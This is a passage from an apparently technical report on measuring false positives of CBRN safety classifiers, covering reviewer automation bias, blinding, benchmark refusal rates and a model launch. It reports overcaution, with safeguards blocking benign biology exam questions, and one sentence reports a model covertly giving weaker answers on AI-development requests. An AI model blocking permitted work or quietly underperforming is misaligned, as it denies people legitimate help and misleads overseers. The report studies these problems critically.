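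Experience seems to help reviewers resist false flags, although studies disagree about how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm et al., 2025), nine radiologists read brain scans with and without AI findings, some of which were false. Trainees rated 63% of the falsely flagged spots as certainly normal without the AI, but only 23% when they saw the flags. The three most experienced readers gave that rating to 63% in both cases. Two of the nine radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted because of the legal risk.

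The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a larger experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong AI suggestions misled even specialists. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with category suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On the images with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Another review, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

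The effect can also be small. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants first gave their own diagnosis and could change it after seeing the AI's. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students. Committing to an answer first may well have protected these participants, but the studies differ in too many ways to attribute the smaller effect to that alone.

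### Checking labels that an AI suggests

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara hired 410 people to label quotes from community conversations by theme. In the main test, five people read each of 200 quotes about vaccines and health, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Without help, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. When annotators saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them.

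Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the human labels. Its average F1 score rose from 0.47 against the unaided labels to 0.79 against the assisted ones, although GPT-4's own labels were the same in both cases. A developer does something similar when it grades its classifier against the verdicts of people who saw the flags. The annotators failed basic comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without, so they weren't simply careless. But they were crowd workers on a subjective task, and Schroeder and colleagues point out that specialists might be harder to influence.

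Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task with objectively correct answers. They showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. Participants caught 82% of the planted errors when the figure was misspelled or invented, about 77% when it came from the wrong year or category, and only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the labelling rules.

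That last figure is the most relevant to weapons classifiers, whose mistakes mostly involve cases near the boundary of a rule. Every participant saw suggestions, so they may have missed some errors because the rules were difficult rather than because they deferred to the suggestions. Beck and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, and that a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. Later answers showed no clear effect of whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. A short run of deliberate errors at the start of a shift may therefore do little to make reviewers more alert.

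### When reviewers dismiss real alarms

Reviewers can also lean towards "harmless" if they stop trusting the classifier. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people lost trust in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed humans overall. A reviewer whose last fifty flags were all false positives, such as commit hashes and homework, will probably read the next one less carefully and may miss a real case.

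Research on visual search also suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is a further reason to worry. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most such misses to lapses of attention. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained searchers, including radiologists and airport screeners, have the same problem.

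Reviewers tend to miss whichever kind of exchange is rare in the queue. If only 10% of flags are correct, they will tend to miss the harmful exchanges. If they have confirmed 300 flags in a row, they are likely to overlook a benign exchange. The size of the effect may differ from that in image searches, because reading a conversation is a different task.

Reviewers' tendency to dismiss alarms can't explain a count of zero false positives, because a reviewer who wrongly clears harmful content adds to that count. When a developer reports zero, the mistake to worry about is that reviewers may have confirmed flags on benign content.

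### The limit when reviewers make mistakes

The effect of such mistakes on the earlier limit is simple to calculate. Let *s* be the long-run false share of flags, and let *c* now stand for the fraction of benign flags that reviewers wrongly confirm. A reviewer rejects a flag if it is benign and they notice, which happens with probability *s*(1 − *c*). If reviewers reject none of *n* independent flags, the earlier zero-count limit applies to this probability, and dividing it by 1 − *c* gives the limit on the false share:

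*s* = (1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)) / (1 − *c*).

| Benign flags wrongly confirmed (*c*) | 20 flags, none rejected | 100 flags | 400 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 3.0% | 0.75% |
| 50% | 28% | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| 69% | 45% | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| 90% | no limit | 30% | 7.5% |
| 99% | no limit | no limit | 75% |

"No limit" means that the formula gives more than 100%. With 20 flags and *c* at 90%, reviewers would reject none of the flags about 12% of the time even if all of them were benign. The 69% row comes from the experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which participants missed 69% of errors when they had to understand the rules. In the study by Bernstein and colleagues, *c* for radiologists rose from about 51% without a false alarm to 86% with one. With those values, the limit after 100 flags would rise from 6% to 21%.

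The limit still holds if reviewers also reject some harmful flags by mistake, because those rejections make a count of zero even less likely. The formula's *c* rises when reviewers confirm more benign flags, whether they do so out of deference to the classifier or ignorance of virology.

Reviewing many more flags can compensate for careless reviewers. With *c* at 90%, it takes about 1,000 flags without a rejection to reach the 3% limit that perfect reviewers reach with 100. The developer can't learn *c* from the review itself, because a careless reviewer who confirms every flag leaves the same record as a careful one who finds no errors.

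### Hiding the flag

A developer can reduce *c* by hiding the classifier's verdict, and can use test items to estimate what remains. Before drawing the sample, it should settle the labelling rule and check that the reviewers understand it. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), five labellers judged whether AI models had given real help with dangerous requests. Before starting on the main set, they independently judged the same ten responses, discussed their disagreements, and refined the instructions.

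If the queue contains only flagged exchanges, reviewers will know that the classifier flagged everything they see, even when the screen hides the flag and the score. The developer therefore has to mix in unflagged exchanges on similar subjects. If it added recipes and cover letters instead, reviewers could easily pick out the flagged items. In the invented service, where all 400 flags fell among 10,000 exchanges on advanced biology, the developer could add 400 unflagged exchanges from the same group, preferably ones that scored just below the threshold. This would also make correct flags a smaller part of the queue, so benign exchanges would no longer be a rare target.

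The text itself can reveal the flag. If the classifier stops an answer partway, the answer ends mid-sentence, and the user's next message may well ask what went wrong. The developer should remove such follow-up messages and cut some unflagged answers short at similar points. Alternatively, it could have the model finish the blocked answer for reviewers only, although the model might not write exactly what it would have written for the user. The developer must also hide the account's status, since a ban would reveal the flag.

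A developer can estimate *c* with control items, whose labels it already knows. The share of benign controls that reviewers call harmful estimates the share of benign flags they would wrongly confirm, provided the controls are about as hard as the classifier's real mistakes. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, misspelled figures would have put *c* at 18%, while errors of rule interpretation put it at 69%. The developer of a CBRN classifier would similarly underestimate *c* if it used only commit hashes as controls. Better controls would be borderline exchanges that several specialists have agreed are benign. The queue also needs some harmful controls, to catch reviewers who clear everything.

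The number of controls matters too. If a reviewer correctly clears all 20 benign controls, then by the same zero-count formula *c* could still be as high as 14%. If a developer shows reviewers the flag, it has to show a flag on the controls as well, or it will measure how reviewers behave without one.

Two experts should then label every item without consulting each other. Suppose each wrongly confirms half of the benign flags, and a flag counts as a false positive if either expert calls it benign. If their mistakes are independent, they will both confirm only a quarter of the benign flags, and the limit after 20 flags falls from 28% to about 19%. If they make the same mistakes, the second expert adds nothing. Seeing the flag makes shared mistakes more likely. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% without suggestions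 to as much as 38% with them. Experts who both saw the flag may therefore agree often only because it influenced them both.

The experts should record their labels before any discussion. Otherwise, the more senior or more confident one may decide the result for both. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets, and having two people search together was among those that failed. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of text labelling in several languages, annotators record their own judgement before they see the language model's, so that it doesn't influence them. The classifier's developer can likewise reveal the flag once the labels are recorded, so that reviewers can pass on any real threat they find. The developer should keep the original labels for the measurement even if a reviewer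 then changes their mind.

To test whether the blinding worked, the developer can ask reviewers to guess which exchanges the classifier flagged. If the classifier works, reviewers should do better than chance over the whole queue even when blinded, because harmful exchanges are more likely to be flagged. The developer can therefore look only at the exchanges that each reviewer labelled benign. If reviewers still guess better than chance on these, some clue to the flag has probably survived the blinding.

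At two minutes per exchange, two experts would need about 53 hours in total to read 800 exchanges each, plus time for the controls. Some exchanges would take much longer, but reviewing a month's flags from the invented service this way would still be manageable.

Even when reviewers are blinded, wrongly clearing a harmful exchange and wrongly labelling a benign one harmful have unequal consequences. Separating measurement from enforcement helps, because the reviewers' labels then don't restore or close anyone's account. The radiologists in the study by Bernstein and colleagues accepted slightly fewer false alarms when they thought the AI's result would be deleted. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward. Reviewers' incentives can therefore matter, and a developer that criticises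 reviewers only for clearing harmful exchanges should expect them to clear very few.

### Who should review

The people who know most about the science often can't see the conversations, and those who can see them often have a stake in the result. A rough comparison looks like this:

| Reviewer | Scientific knowledge | Independence | Access to users' conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers who built the classifier | Varies | Low | Usually |
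| Staff who enforce the usage policy | Usually limited | Moderate | Yes |
| In-house weapons specialists from another team | High | Moderate | Yes |
| Outside scientists | High | Higher, though the developer pays them | By special arrangement |
| Government weapons experts | High, including secret details | High | Rarely |

Security clearance matters most when reviewing content about nuclear weapons. Reviewers without clearance may not recognise that an innocent-looking detail is sensitive, but cleared reviewers may not be allowed to explain their verdicts to the developer. The government experts who checked Anthropic's nuclear classifier saw only synthetic prompts, so they could not judge flags on real users' prompts.

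A carefully written rule can reduce the need for specialists. The labellers in the study by Timm and colleagues were red-teamers without specialist training in the weapons fields. For the most technical requests, they judged whether an answer was specific and consistent enough for an expert to check, not whether it was correct. Their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.80), but under this rule they would label a detailed but completely wrong recipe as harmful. Under a material-help rule, the same recipe might well be benign, and only a specialist could tell.

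For most developers, the best pair of reviewers is probably an in-house specialist who didn't help build the classifier or write the policy, and an outside scientist who reads the exchanges on the developer's own systems. The developer can remove users' names for the outside scientist. If the policy treats verified scientists differently, though, the developer has to show which users are verified so the reviewer can apply the rule. Given what Beck and colleagues found, the developer might also choose at least one reviewer who is sceptical of AI. The people who wrote the policy can still answer questions about what it means, as long as they do so before anyone labels the sample.

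### Re-reading only the disagreements

Giving a second review only to the cases where the human and the classifier disagreed biases the result in the classifier's favour, even if the second reviewer is completely blinded. Statisticians call this practice discrepant analysis.

Timm and colleagues compared human labels on 600 responses with the verdicts of an automated evaluator, which judged whether each response gave real help with a dangerous request. The two disagreed on 84 responses. The evaluator had flagged 10 that the labeller called harmless and missed 74 that the labeller called harmful. Reviewers then labelled the 84 again, seeing only the request and the response. They changed 2 of the 10 labels and 16 of the 74. Nobody reviewed the other 516 responses again in this pass.

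Because there are only two labels, changing the human label on a disagreement always makes it match the evaluator's. The second pass could therefore reduce the evaluator's apparent mistakes but not add any. Some of the 516 labels that agreed with the evaluator were presumably wrong too, and correcting those would have revealed new mistakes. The last column assumes that a second reading would have changed 5% of the 516.

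| | First labels | After re-reading the 84 | If 5% of the other 516 had also changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 10/340 = 2.9% | 8/354 = 2.3% | 17/346 = 4.9% |
| Share of harmful responses missed | 74/260 = 28.5% | 58/246 = 23.6% | 75/254 = 29.5% |

In that case both error rates would have risen instead of fallen. A change of 5% is quite plausible. A kappa of 0.80 with this mix of labels means two labellers disagreed on roughly one response in ten.

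*WhoSaidIt* has a similar weakness in its second stage, when an expert re-reads examples chosen mainly because the human and model labels disagreed. This is a good way to find labels that people overlooked, and the model did find some. But the expert will seldom see an example where the annotator and the model made the same mistake.

Discrepant analysis can reduce a small reported number of false positives to zero. Suppose the first reviewers call 12 of the invented service's 400 flags benign. A senior panel re-reads only those 12 and decides that all of them were harmful, so the developer reports no false positives. If the first reviewers were wrong about 3% of the 388 flags they confirmed, the panel missed about 12 benign flags because it never re-read that group.

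The panel should therefore also read a random sample of the confirmed flags, mixed in with the 12 so that it can't tell which are which. If it reads 97 of the 388 confirmed flags, each benign flag it finds in that sample represents four among the 388.

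## Testing the classifier on benign scientific requests

Developers can also estimate a false-positive rate without anyone reviewing flags, by running the classifier on requests they already know to be harmless. Every flag on this benign test set is a false positive, so the number of flags divided by the number of requests estimates the false-positive rate. Someone still has to apply a labelling rule, but they do it before the classifier runs, so its output can't influence them. Outsiders can run the test too, because it requires access to the model but not to users' conversations.

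As with the nuclear test, the result doesn't give the classifier's precision on live traffic. It also applies only to requests like those in the set, and a different set can produce a very different result.

### Easy and hard chemistry questions

Sharma and colleagues ran their chemical-weapons classifiers on chemistry questions from two public collections. The classifiers flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, many at school or college level. They flagged 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine.

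The rate for a mixed set is the average of the rates for its parts, weighted by their size. If a share *w* of the questions comes from GPQA and the rest from MMLU, the classifiers' false-positive rate is

*f* = 26.05% × *w* + 1.50% × (1 − *w*).

| Share of GPQA questions | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 13.8% |
| 100% | 26.1% |

A developer could truthfully report any of these figures as the rate on "benign chemistry questions". Readers need the separate rates so that they can weight them to match the work they have in mind, since a school and a pharmaceutical company would want very different weights.

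Sharma and colleagues attribute the high rate on GPQA to the classifiers' limited ability to interpret difficult chemistry. They expect the problem to shrink as models improve, because larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on both collections at the same level of robustness to attacks.

Another test used 1,000 chemistry queries from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The model refused 3.6% of these, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. Engineers improving the classifiers need the 3.4% figure, but chemists using the service are affected by the full 7%. A language model selected the queries by whether they concerned chemistry, so the 3.4% may include harmful queries that were correctly blocked.

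Sharma and colleagues had also used WildChat to set the thresholds, so it was not an entirely independent test. They chose the most effective thresholds that kept false positives on WildChat within fixed limits (5% for single-turn queries). A low rate on WildChat was therefore partly a result of how the thresholds were chosen, whereas the procedure placed no limit on the rate on GPQA.

### Refusals on production traffic

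To measure the effect on ordinary users, Sharma and colleagues ran the chemical-weapons classifiers on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With a count that small, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The GPQA rate for the same classifiers is nearly 70 times as high as the increase in refusals on Claude.ai.

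The 0.38% figure covers only chemical weapons, so it doesn't apply to CBRN classifiers in general. Two other systems in the paper covered CBRN weapons more broadly. An early prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, and an improved version had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

The matching figure in the follow-up by Cunningham and colleagues is 0.05%, from a December 2025 shadow deployment in which the system scored Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic alongside the live service. They compare this with the earlier 0.38%, which suggests that refusals fell by a factor of more than seven. But they also rebuilt a system of the older design, with thresholds set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, and their comparison table lists its refusal rate as 0.073%. The new system refused about a third less than that baseline. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%. Stricter thresholds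 probably explain much of the fall from 0.38%, along with differences in what the classifiers covered and whose traffic they scored.

Neither paper gives human labels for the flagged traffic, so both use refusals as a substitute for false positives. The substitution works only when misuse is rare. In the earlier notation, with *q* for the flag rate, *p* for prevalence and *r* for recall, subtracting the harmful flags from all flags gives

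*f* = (*q* − *rp*) / (1 − *p*).

With a recall of 90%, the two published rates would correspond to these false-positive rates:

| Prevalence | If the system flags 0.38% | If it flags 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.379% | 0.049% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.371% | 0.041% |
| 4 in 10,000 | 0.344% | 0.014% |

The refusal rate is a good substitute for the false-positive rate only if misuse is rare compared with flags. If four in 10,000 exchanges were harmful, the first system's refusal rate would still be close to its true false-positive rate, but the second system's would be more than three times its true rate. The refusal rate therefore becomes a poorer substitute as a classifier improves. It was an excellent one for the prototype, since at least 43 of every 44 refusals would have been mistakes even if one conversation in a hundred had been harmful.

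An average over all traffic also hides how often scientists' benign requests are flagged. Cunningham and colleagues found that their linear probe flagged more benign scientific requests than two separate classifiers did, although all three were set to flag the same share of WildChat's general conversations. They don't say how many more, but the WildChat flag rates could not have shown this difference.

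### Claude Fable 5 at launch

These measurements can differ widely for a released product, as they did for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on June 9, 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group could use. When the general public used Fable 5, classifiers passed certain requests about biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers) to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

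Anthropic said the safeguards activated in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Two months later, the company wrote that it had intentionally launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked". Both statements can be true, because most sessions have nothing to do with biology. The 5% figure covers all safeguarded subjects, includes correct flags, and counts sessions rather than requests. If every session contained 20 requests and one session in 20 had a single activation, the rate per request would be 0.25%.

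Outside evaluators found much higher rates wherever their tests contained more science. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected their results:

| Test | Share that Fable 5 refused or passed on |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a mix of ten tests | about 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for AI agents | about 35% |
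| Biology questions from Vals AI | nearly 100% |

Vals AI also published two sets of scores, one using Opus 4.8's replacement answers and one counting every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the model's overall score only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. Only questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after a refusal can account for this drop, so the classifiers must have stopped at least 37.6% of the set.

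These tests were designed to measure capability, and nobody labelled the individual questions as benign or not under a CBRN rule. Some refusals came from the cybersecurity classifier. But exam questions with published answers are unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, so most of the biology refusals were probably false positives under a material-help rule.

The loudest complaints on launch day focused on how Fable 5 handled requests about cutting-edge AI development. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash from AI researchers and developers over a paragraph in the 319-page system card, which disclosed that the model would give weaker answers to these requests without telling users. A test that counts refusals would record such an answer as a success. The biology safeguards, in contrast, openly switched users to another model. These switches were still awkward to count in Claude Code, Anthropic's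 programming tool, because they appeared in a separate log entry and not in the answer. Evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had replied.

### An informal test with 120 exam questions

The self-published *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* gives a more detailed breakdown by subject. It names no author or institution, so it counts as an informal test, but it describes its method clearly enough for others to repeat. The tester sent Fable 5 the first 15 questions from each of eight MMLU subjects, one at a time through Claude Code, and asked for only the letter of the answer. A script counted an error message about Anthropic's usage policy as a block. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions under the same conditions, so a fault in the test software probably didn't cause the blocks.

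Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of the 120, or 36%. The last column gives two-sided Clopper–Pearson intervals, calculated here from the published counts.

| Subject | Blocked, of 15 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 | 100% | 78% to 100% |
| Virology | 11 | 73% | 45% to 92% |
| College chemistry | 9 | 60% | 32% to 84% |
| College medicine | 8 | 53% | 27% to 79% |
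| High-school mathematics | 0 | 0% | 0% to 22% |
| Philosophy | 0 | 0% | 0% to 22% |
| Econometrics | 0 | 0% | 0% to 22% |
| Computer security | 0 | 0% | 0% to 22% |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long the body takes to replenish an energy store after hard exercise. Any reasonable rule that does not ban all biology questions would treat such questions as benign.

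Fifteen questions are enough to establish that the classifier blocked most high-school biology of this kind, because the lower end of the interval is 78%, but they are too few to rank the subjects precisely. The document stresses that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, which would be a strange result for a safeguard against biological weapons. But if the true rates were equal, a gap at least this wide in either direction would occur about 10% of the time. The evidence for a gap between school biology and college chemistry is stronger, because a gap that wide would occur only about 2% of the time if the true rates were equal.

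Each zero is weak evidence on its own. A classifier that blocked one philosophy question in ten would still pass 15 in a row about a fifth of the time. Nobody seriously expects Fable 5's classifier to block that many. Pooling mathematics, philosophy and econometrics gives 0 of 45, which lowers the upper end of the interval to 8%. The intervals also assume a random sample, but the questions were the first 15 in each subject, and neighbouring questions may be similar.

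The headline rate of 36% depends on which subjects the tester chose. Excluding mathematics, philosophy and econometrics raises it to 57% (43 of 75), while counting only those three and computer security lowers it to zero (0 of 60). The computer security result contrasts with Vals AI's report of nearly 100% refusals on cybersecurity questions. The tester suggests that the cybersecurity classifier may respond more to code and practical operations than to concepts, which would explain why an exam didn't trigger it.

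The document says that Anthropic can change the classifier on its servers at any time without changing the model, so the rates apply only to the time of testing. The document is undated, but the classifier blocked every school biology question, which is consistent with its setting at launch.

### What the 85% reduction measures

Anthropic announced a revised biology classifier on August 7. After consulting experts inside and outside the company and rewriting the rules for what to block to describe harmless uses in more detail, it retrained the classifier on new data. In its testing, biology-related switches to a weaker model (by then Opus 5) fell by about 85% across its products. Anthropic expected users to notice the difference when they asked about lab results, symptoms and coursework. The company said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because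 requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to Opus 5.

The 85% is a relative reduction in the number of switches, and so in a flag rate. It doesn't measure the false-positive rate or the precision before or after the update. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 switches and the new one would cause 150 on the same traffic. The change in precision depends on how many of the original 1,000 were in scope, meaning harmful or dual-use in Anthropic's terms.

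| In scope, of the old 1,000 | In scope, of the new 150 | False share before | False share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 99% | 93% |
| 100 | 100 | 90% | 33% |
| 300 | 150 | 70% | 0% |

In the first row, nearly all the remaining switches are still mistakes. In the last row, none are, but the new classifier misses half of the in-scope requests that the old one caught. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, which makes the last row unlikely, although "generally" allows for some misses.

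The share of queries still blocked also depends on the starting rate. If the old classifier was still blocking almost every biology query just before the update, an 85% reduction would leave about 15% of them blocked. That would be a great improvement for users, but still several times the 3.4% rate that Sharma and colleagues found for chemistry conversations. Some of the 15% would be dual-use requests that Anthropic meant to block.

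An average reduction can also be very uneven. After August, a virologist may see nearly as many switches as before, even if a student asking about cell division sees almost none. Rerunning the 120 exam questions would help show where the change occurred, because only the classifier would differ.

### Research tasks from published papers

Comparisons between companies require a common test set. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on biology prompts built from public databases. It notes that developers increasingly advertise lower false-refusal rates, but that these claims rest on "no shared evidence base" for scientific tasks.

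*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) resembles laboratory work more closely than an exam does. Fourteen experts wrote its tasks, including 61 "routine" ones adapted from published research. Most come with data files for the model to analyse. In one, the model must design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as researchers do when developing antivenoms.

Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI received the tasks. Fable 5 was not among them. Some models ran in more than one harness (the software through which a model opens files and uses tools), making 16 combinations of model and harness. Refusal rates on the routine tasks ranged from 7% to 74% across these combinations, and Anthropic's Opus models refused the most.

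In most combinations, the company's filter caused more of the refusals than the model did. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the tasks and the model declined another 4%. When testers asked GPT-5.5 to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of carrying it out, the filter still blocked 40%, but the model's own refusals rose to 20%. Changing the instructions can therefore change the refusal rate measured on the same benign tasks.

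A classifier that looks acceptable on single questions can still make a research assistant unreliable on longer tasks, because each step is another chance for a false flag. Wintermute and colleagues note that a refusal at any step can make the whole task fail. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, and any false flag ended the task, a 50-step task would fail about 39% of the time.

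Each combination made 183 attempts, three at each routine task, but attempts at the same task tend to have the same result, so the refusal rates are less precise than 183 independent attempts would give. For a refusal rate of 40%, the 95% interval is about 33% to 47% if all attempts are independent, and 29% to 53% if attempts at the same task always have the same result. About a tenth of all runs in the study produced no usable result. Wintermute and colleagues counted these as not blocked, which may have lowered the refusal rates slightly.

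Whether the refusals are false positives depends on the labelling rule. Wintermute and colleagues say the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe" and that a developer might reasonably refuse some of them. Publication in a journal shows that reviewers accepted the research, but an AI developer may want a stricter standard. A task involving a toxin could well fall under the dual-use work that Anthropic intends Fable 5 to pass on, in which case refusing it would be correct under Anthropic's rule. The benchmark is best read as measuring how much published biology each system refuses.

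### Open classifiers on forty routine tasks

Companies combine several safeguards, so an outside test of their products usually can't isolate the classifier. The biotechnology software company LatchBio, whose staff helped create the benchmark, tried to test classifiers alone by using ones that anyone can download. For *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, LatchBio took 40 of the routine tasks, pasted their data files into the text and ran each classifier three times, using the majority verdict.

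| Classifier | Routine tasks flagged, of 40 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 22 | 55% |
| Qwen3Guard | 14 | 35% |
| WildGuard | 11 | 28% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 11 | 28% |

With 40 tasks, the 95% interval for Llama Guard 4 is 38% to 71%, and for the last two it is 15% to 44%. A fifth classifier, Nemotron, flagged about 12%. The sixth, Shieldstral, returns a score, and its rate ranged from zero to more than half depending on the threshold the user chose. A low rate on a benign set is weak evidence of a good classifier without evidence of recall, because a classifier that never flags anything would score zero.

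The most frequently flagged tasks named a well-known disease or hazard. Five of the six classifiers flagged a toolkit for editing the *Salmonella* genome, and four flagged a diagnostic test for Ebola. LatchBio suspects that the classifiers react to such names instead of the work. The classifiers sometimes gave reasons unrelated to the task, as when Qwen3Guard labelled a plan to control malaria with genetically altered mosquitoes as sexual content.

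gpt-oss-safeguard produced more sensible reasoning about the same malaria task. LatchBio had given it a written policy under which defensive biology is safe if it provides no meaningful help towards dangerous pathogens. The model classified the work as defensive but flagged it on the grounds that the detailed engineering would provide such help. LatchBio counts this as a mistake because the task came from legitimate research, but the verdict is at least arguable under the wording of LatchBio's own policy.

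The test used general-purpose safety classifiers, most of which applied their own categories instead of LatchBio's policy. When the text included long genetic sequences, one classifier, WildGuard, sometimes repeated itself or made up sequences instead of giving a verdict. The results can't be applied to the specialised CBRN classifiers that Anthropic or OpenAI run.

### Limits of benign test sets

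Exam questions are a poor substitute for users' requests. They come without earlier messages or uploaded files, and in the 120-question test each answer was a single letter, which gave an output classifier almost nothing to score. A benign test set can reveal false positives only on the kinds of content its makers thought to include, and biology exams don't contain the commit hashes that triggered Anthropic's filters.

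Weighting the subjects to match real traffic would correct for their proportions but not for these differences. If a developer knows that 2% of its requests concern college chemistry, it can give that subject a weight of 2%, but the estimate would still rely on the classifier flagging students' rambling questions at the same rate as tidy exam items.

Synthetic requests are also too clean, as Anthropic found when its nuclear classifier passed a synthetic test and then flagged conversations about the news. The usual methods of generating synthetic data encourage this. Sharma and colleagues advise developers to keep the benign examples in automatically generated training data away from the boundary between benign and harmful, because ambiguous examples make training noisy. That is reasonable for training, but a test set built the same way would leave out the requests a classifier is most likely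 to get wrong.

Public sets can also leak into training. If a developer's pool of harmless examples contains half of the test questions and the classifier has learned to pass them all, a real false positive rate of 36% will appear as 18%. Leakage can be indirect. Sharma and colleagues found in early experiments that they could reduce false positives by adding the harmless topics that a previous version had flagged too often. This improves the classifier, but if the developer finds those topics with a benign test set, that set is no longer an independent check.

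Keeping the questions private helps only until someone runs them on the developer's servers. To use Fable 5 at launch, customers had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private reasoning test on those terms. Wintermute and colleagues restrict access to their full benchmark and have published only two example tasks, one of them routine. This makes leakage less likely, but it also keeps most readers from judging whether the other 60 routine tasks are benign.

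## A complete measurement and how to report it

A developer needs people to label live flags to learn what share of them are correct, because a benign test set cannot show this. The invented service, with 10 million exchanges and 400 flags in a month, is big enough to illustrate such a study from planning to publication. Most of its flags are correct this time, unlike in earlier examples, where most were wrong, but the developer doesn't know that yet.

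### Decisions before anyone reads a flag

The developer first writes down the labelling rule. An exchange is harmful if the answer would bring someone with basic technical training meaningfully closer to a known CBRN weapon. Two experts separately label every item as harmful, benign or undecided, and a flag counts as confirmed only if both label it harmful. The developer also decides to count flags when a user is denied an answer, before any later check clears some of them.

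It can afford to have experts read all 400 flags, so the main sample-size decision is how many control items to include. It chooses 100 harmful and 100 benign ones. If precision turns out to be near 75%, the 95% interval will then extend about 6 percentage points either side of the estimate, compared with nearly 9 points if it used only 25 controls of each kind. It also adds 400 unflagged exchanges that scored just below the threshold to keep the experts blinded, which brings the queue to 1,000 items.

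Fixing the sample size in advance prevents a developer from stopping when the results look good. If 76% of flags are correct and staff read them in batches of five, about one batch in four will contain no false positives. The chance of at least one such batch among the first ten is about 95%. A team that stopped after such a batch could truthfully report that its latest review had found no false positives.

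### Correcting for the experts' mistakes

The experts confirm 300 of the 400 flags, or 75%. On the controls, they correctly label 96 of the 100 harmful items and 92 of the 100 benign ones. So the 300 confirmed flags probably include some benign exchanges, and the other 100 probably include some harmful ones.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978. They were concerned with health surveys, which estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here the experts are the imperfect test. Let *P* be the true precision, *A* the share of flags the experts confirm, *H* the share of harmful controls they recognise and *B* the share of benign controls they recognise. The experts confirm a fraction *H* of the harmful flags and, by mistake, a fraction 1 − *B* of the benign ones, so

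*A* = *HP* + (1 − *B*)(1 − *P*).

Solving for *P* gives

*P* = (*A* + *B* − 1) / (*H* + *B* − 1) = (0.75 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.67 / 0.88,

or about 76%. On this estimate, 305 of the flags were harmful and 95 were benign. The experts missed about 12 of the harmful ones and wrongly confirmed about 8 of the benign ones, so their mistakes nearly cancelled.

The experts' errors wouldn't cancel out for a classifier whose flags were mostly wrong. If the same experts had confirmed only 40 of the 400 flags, the apparent precision would be 10%, but the corrected figure would be about 2%. Most of the 40 confirmations would be mistakes, because the experts would have so many benign flags to misjudge.

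The interval has to include uncertainty about the experts as well as about the flags. A standard approximation for the variance is

Var(*P*) ≈ [Var(*A*) + *P*² Var(*H*) + (1 − *P*)² Var(*B*)] / (*H* + *B* − 1)²,

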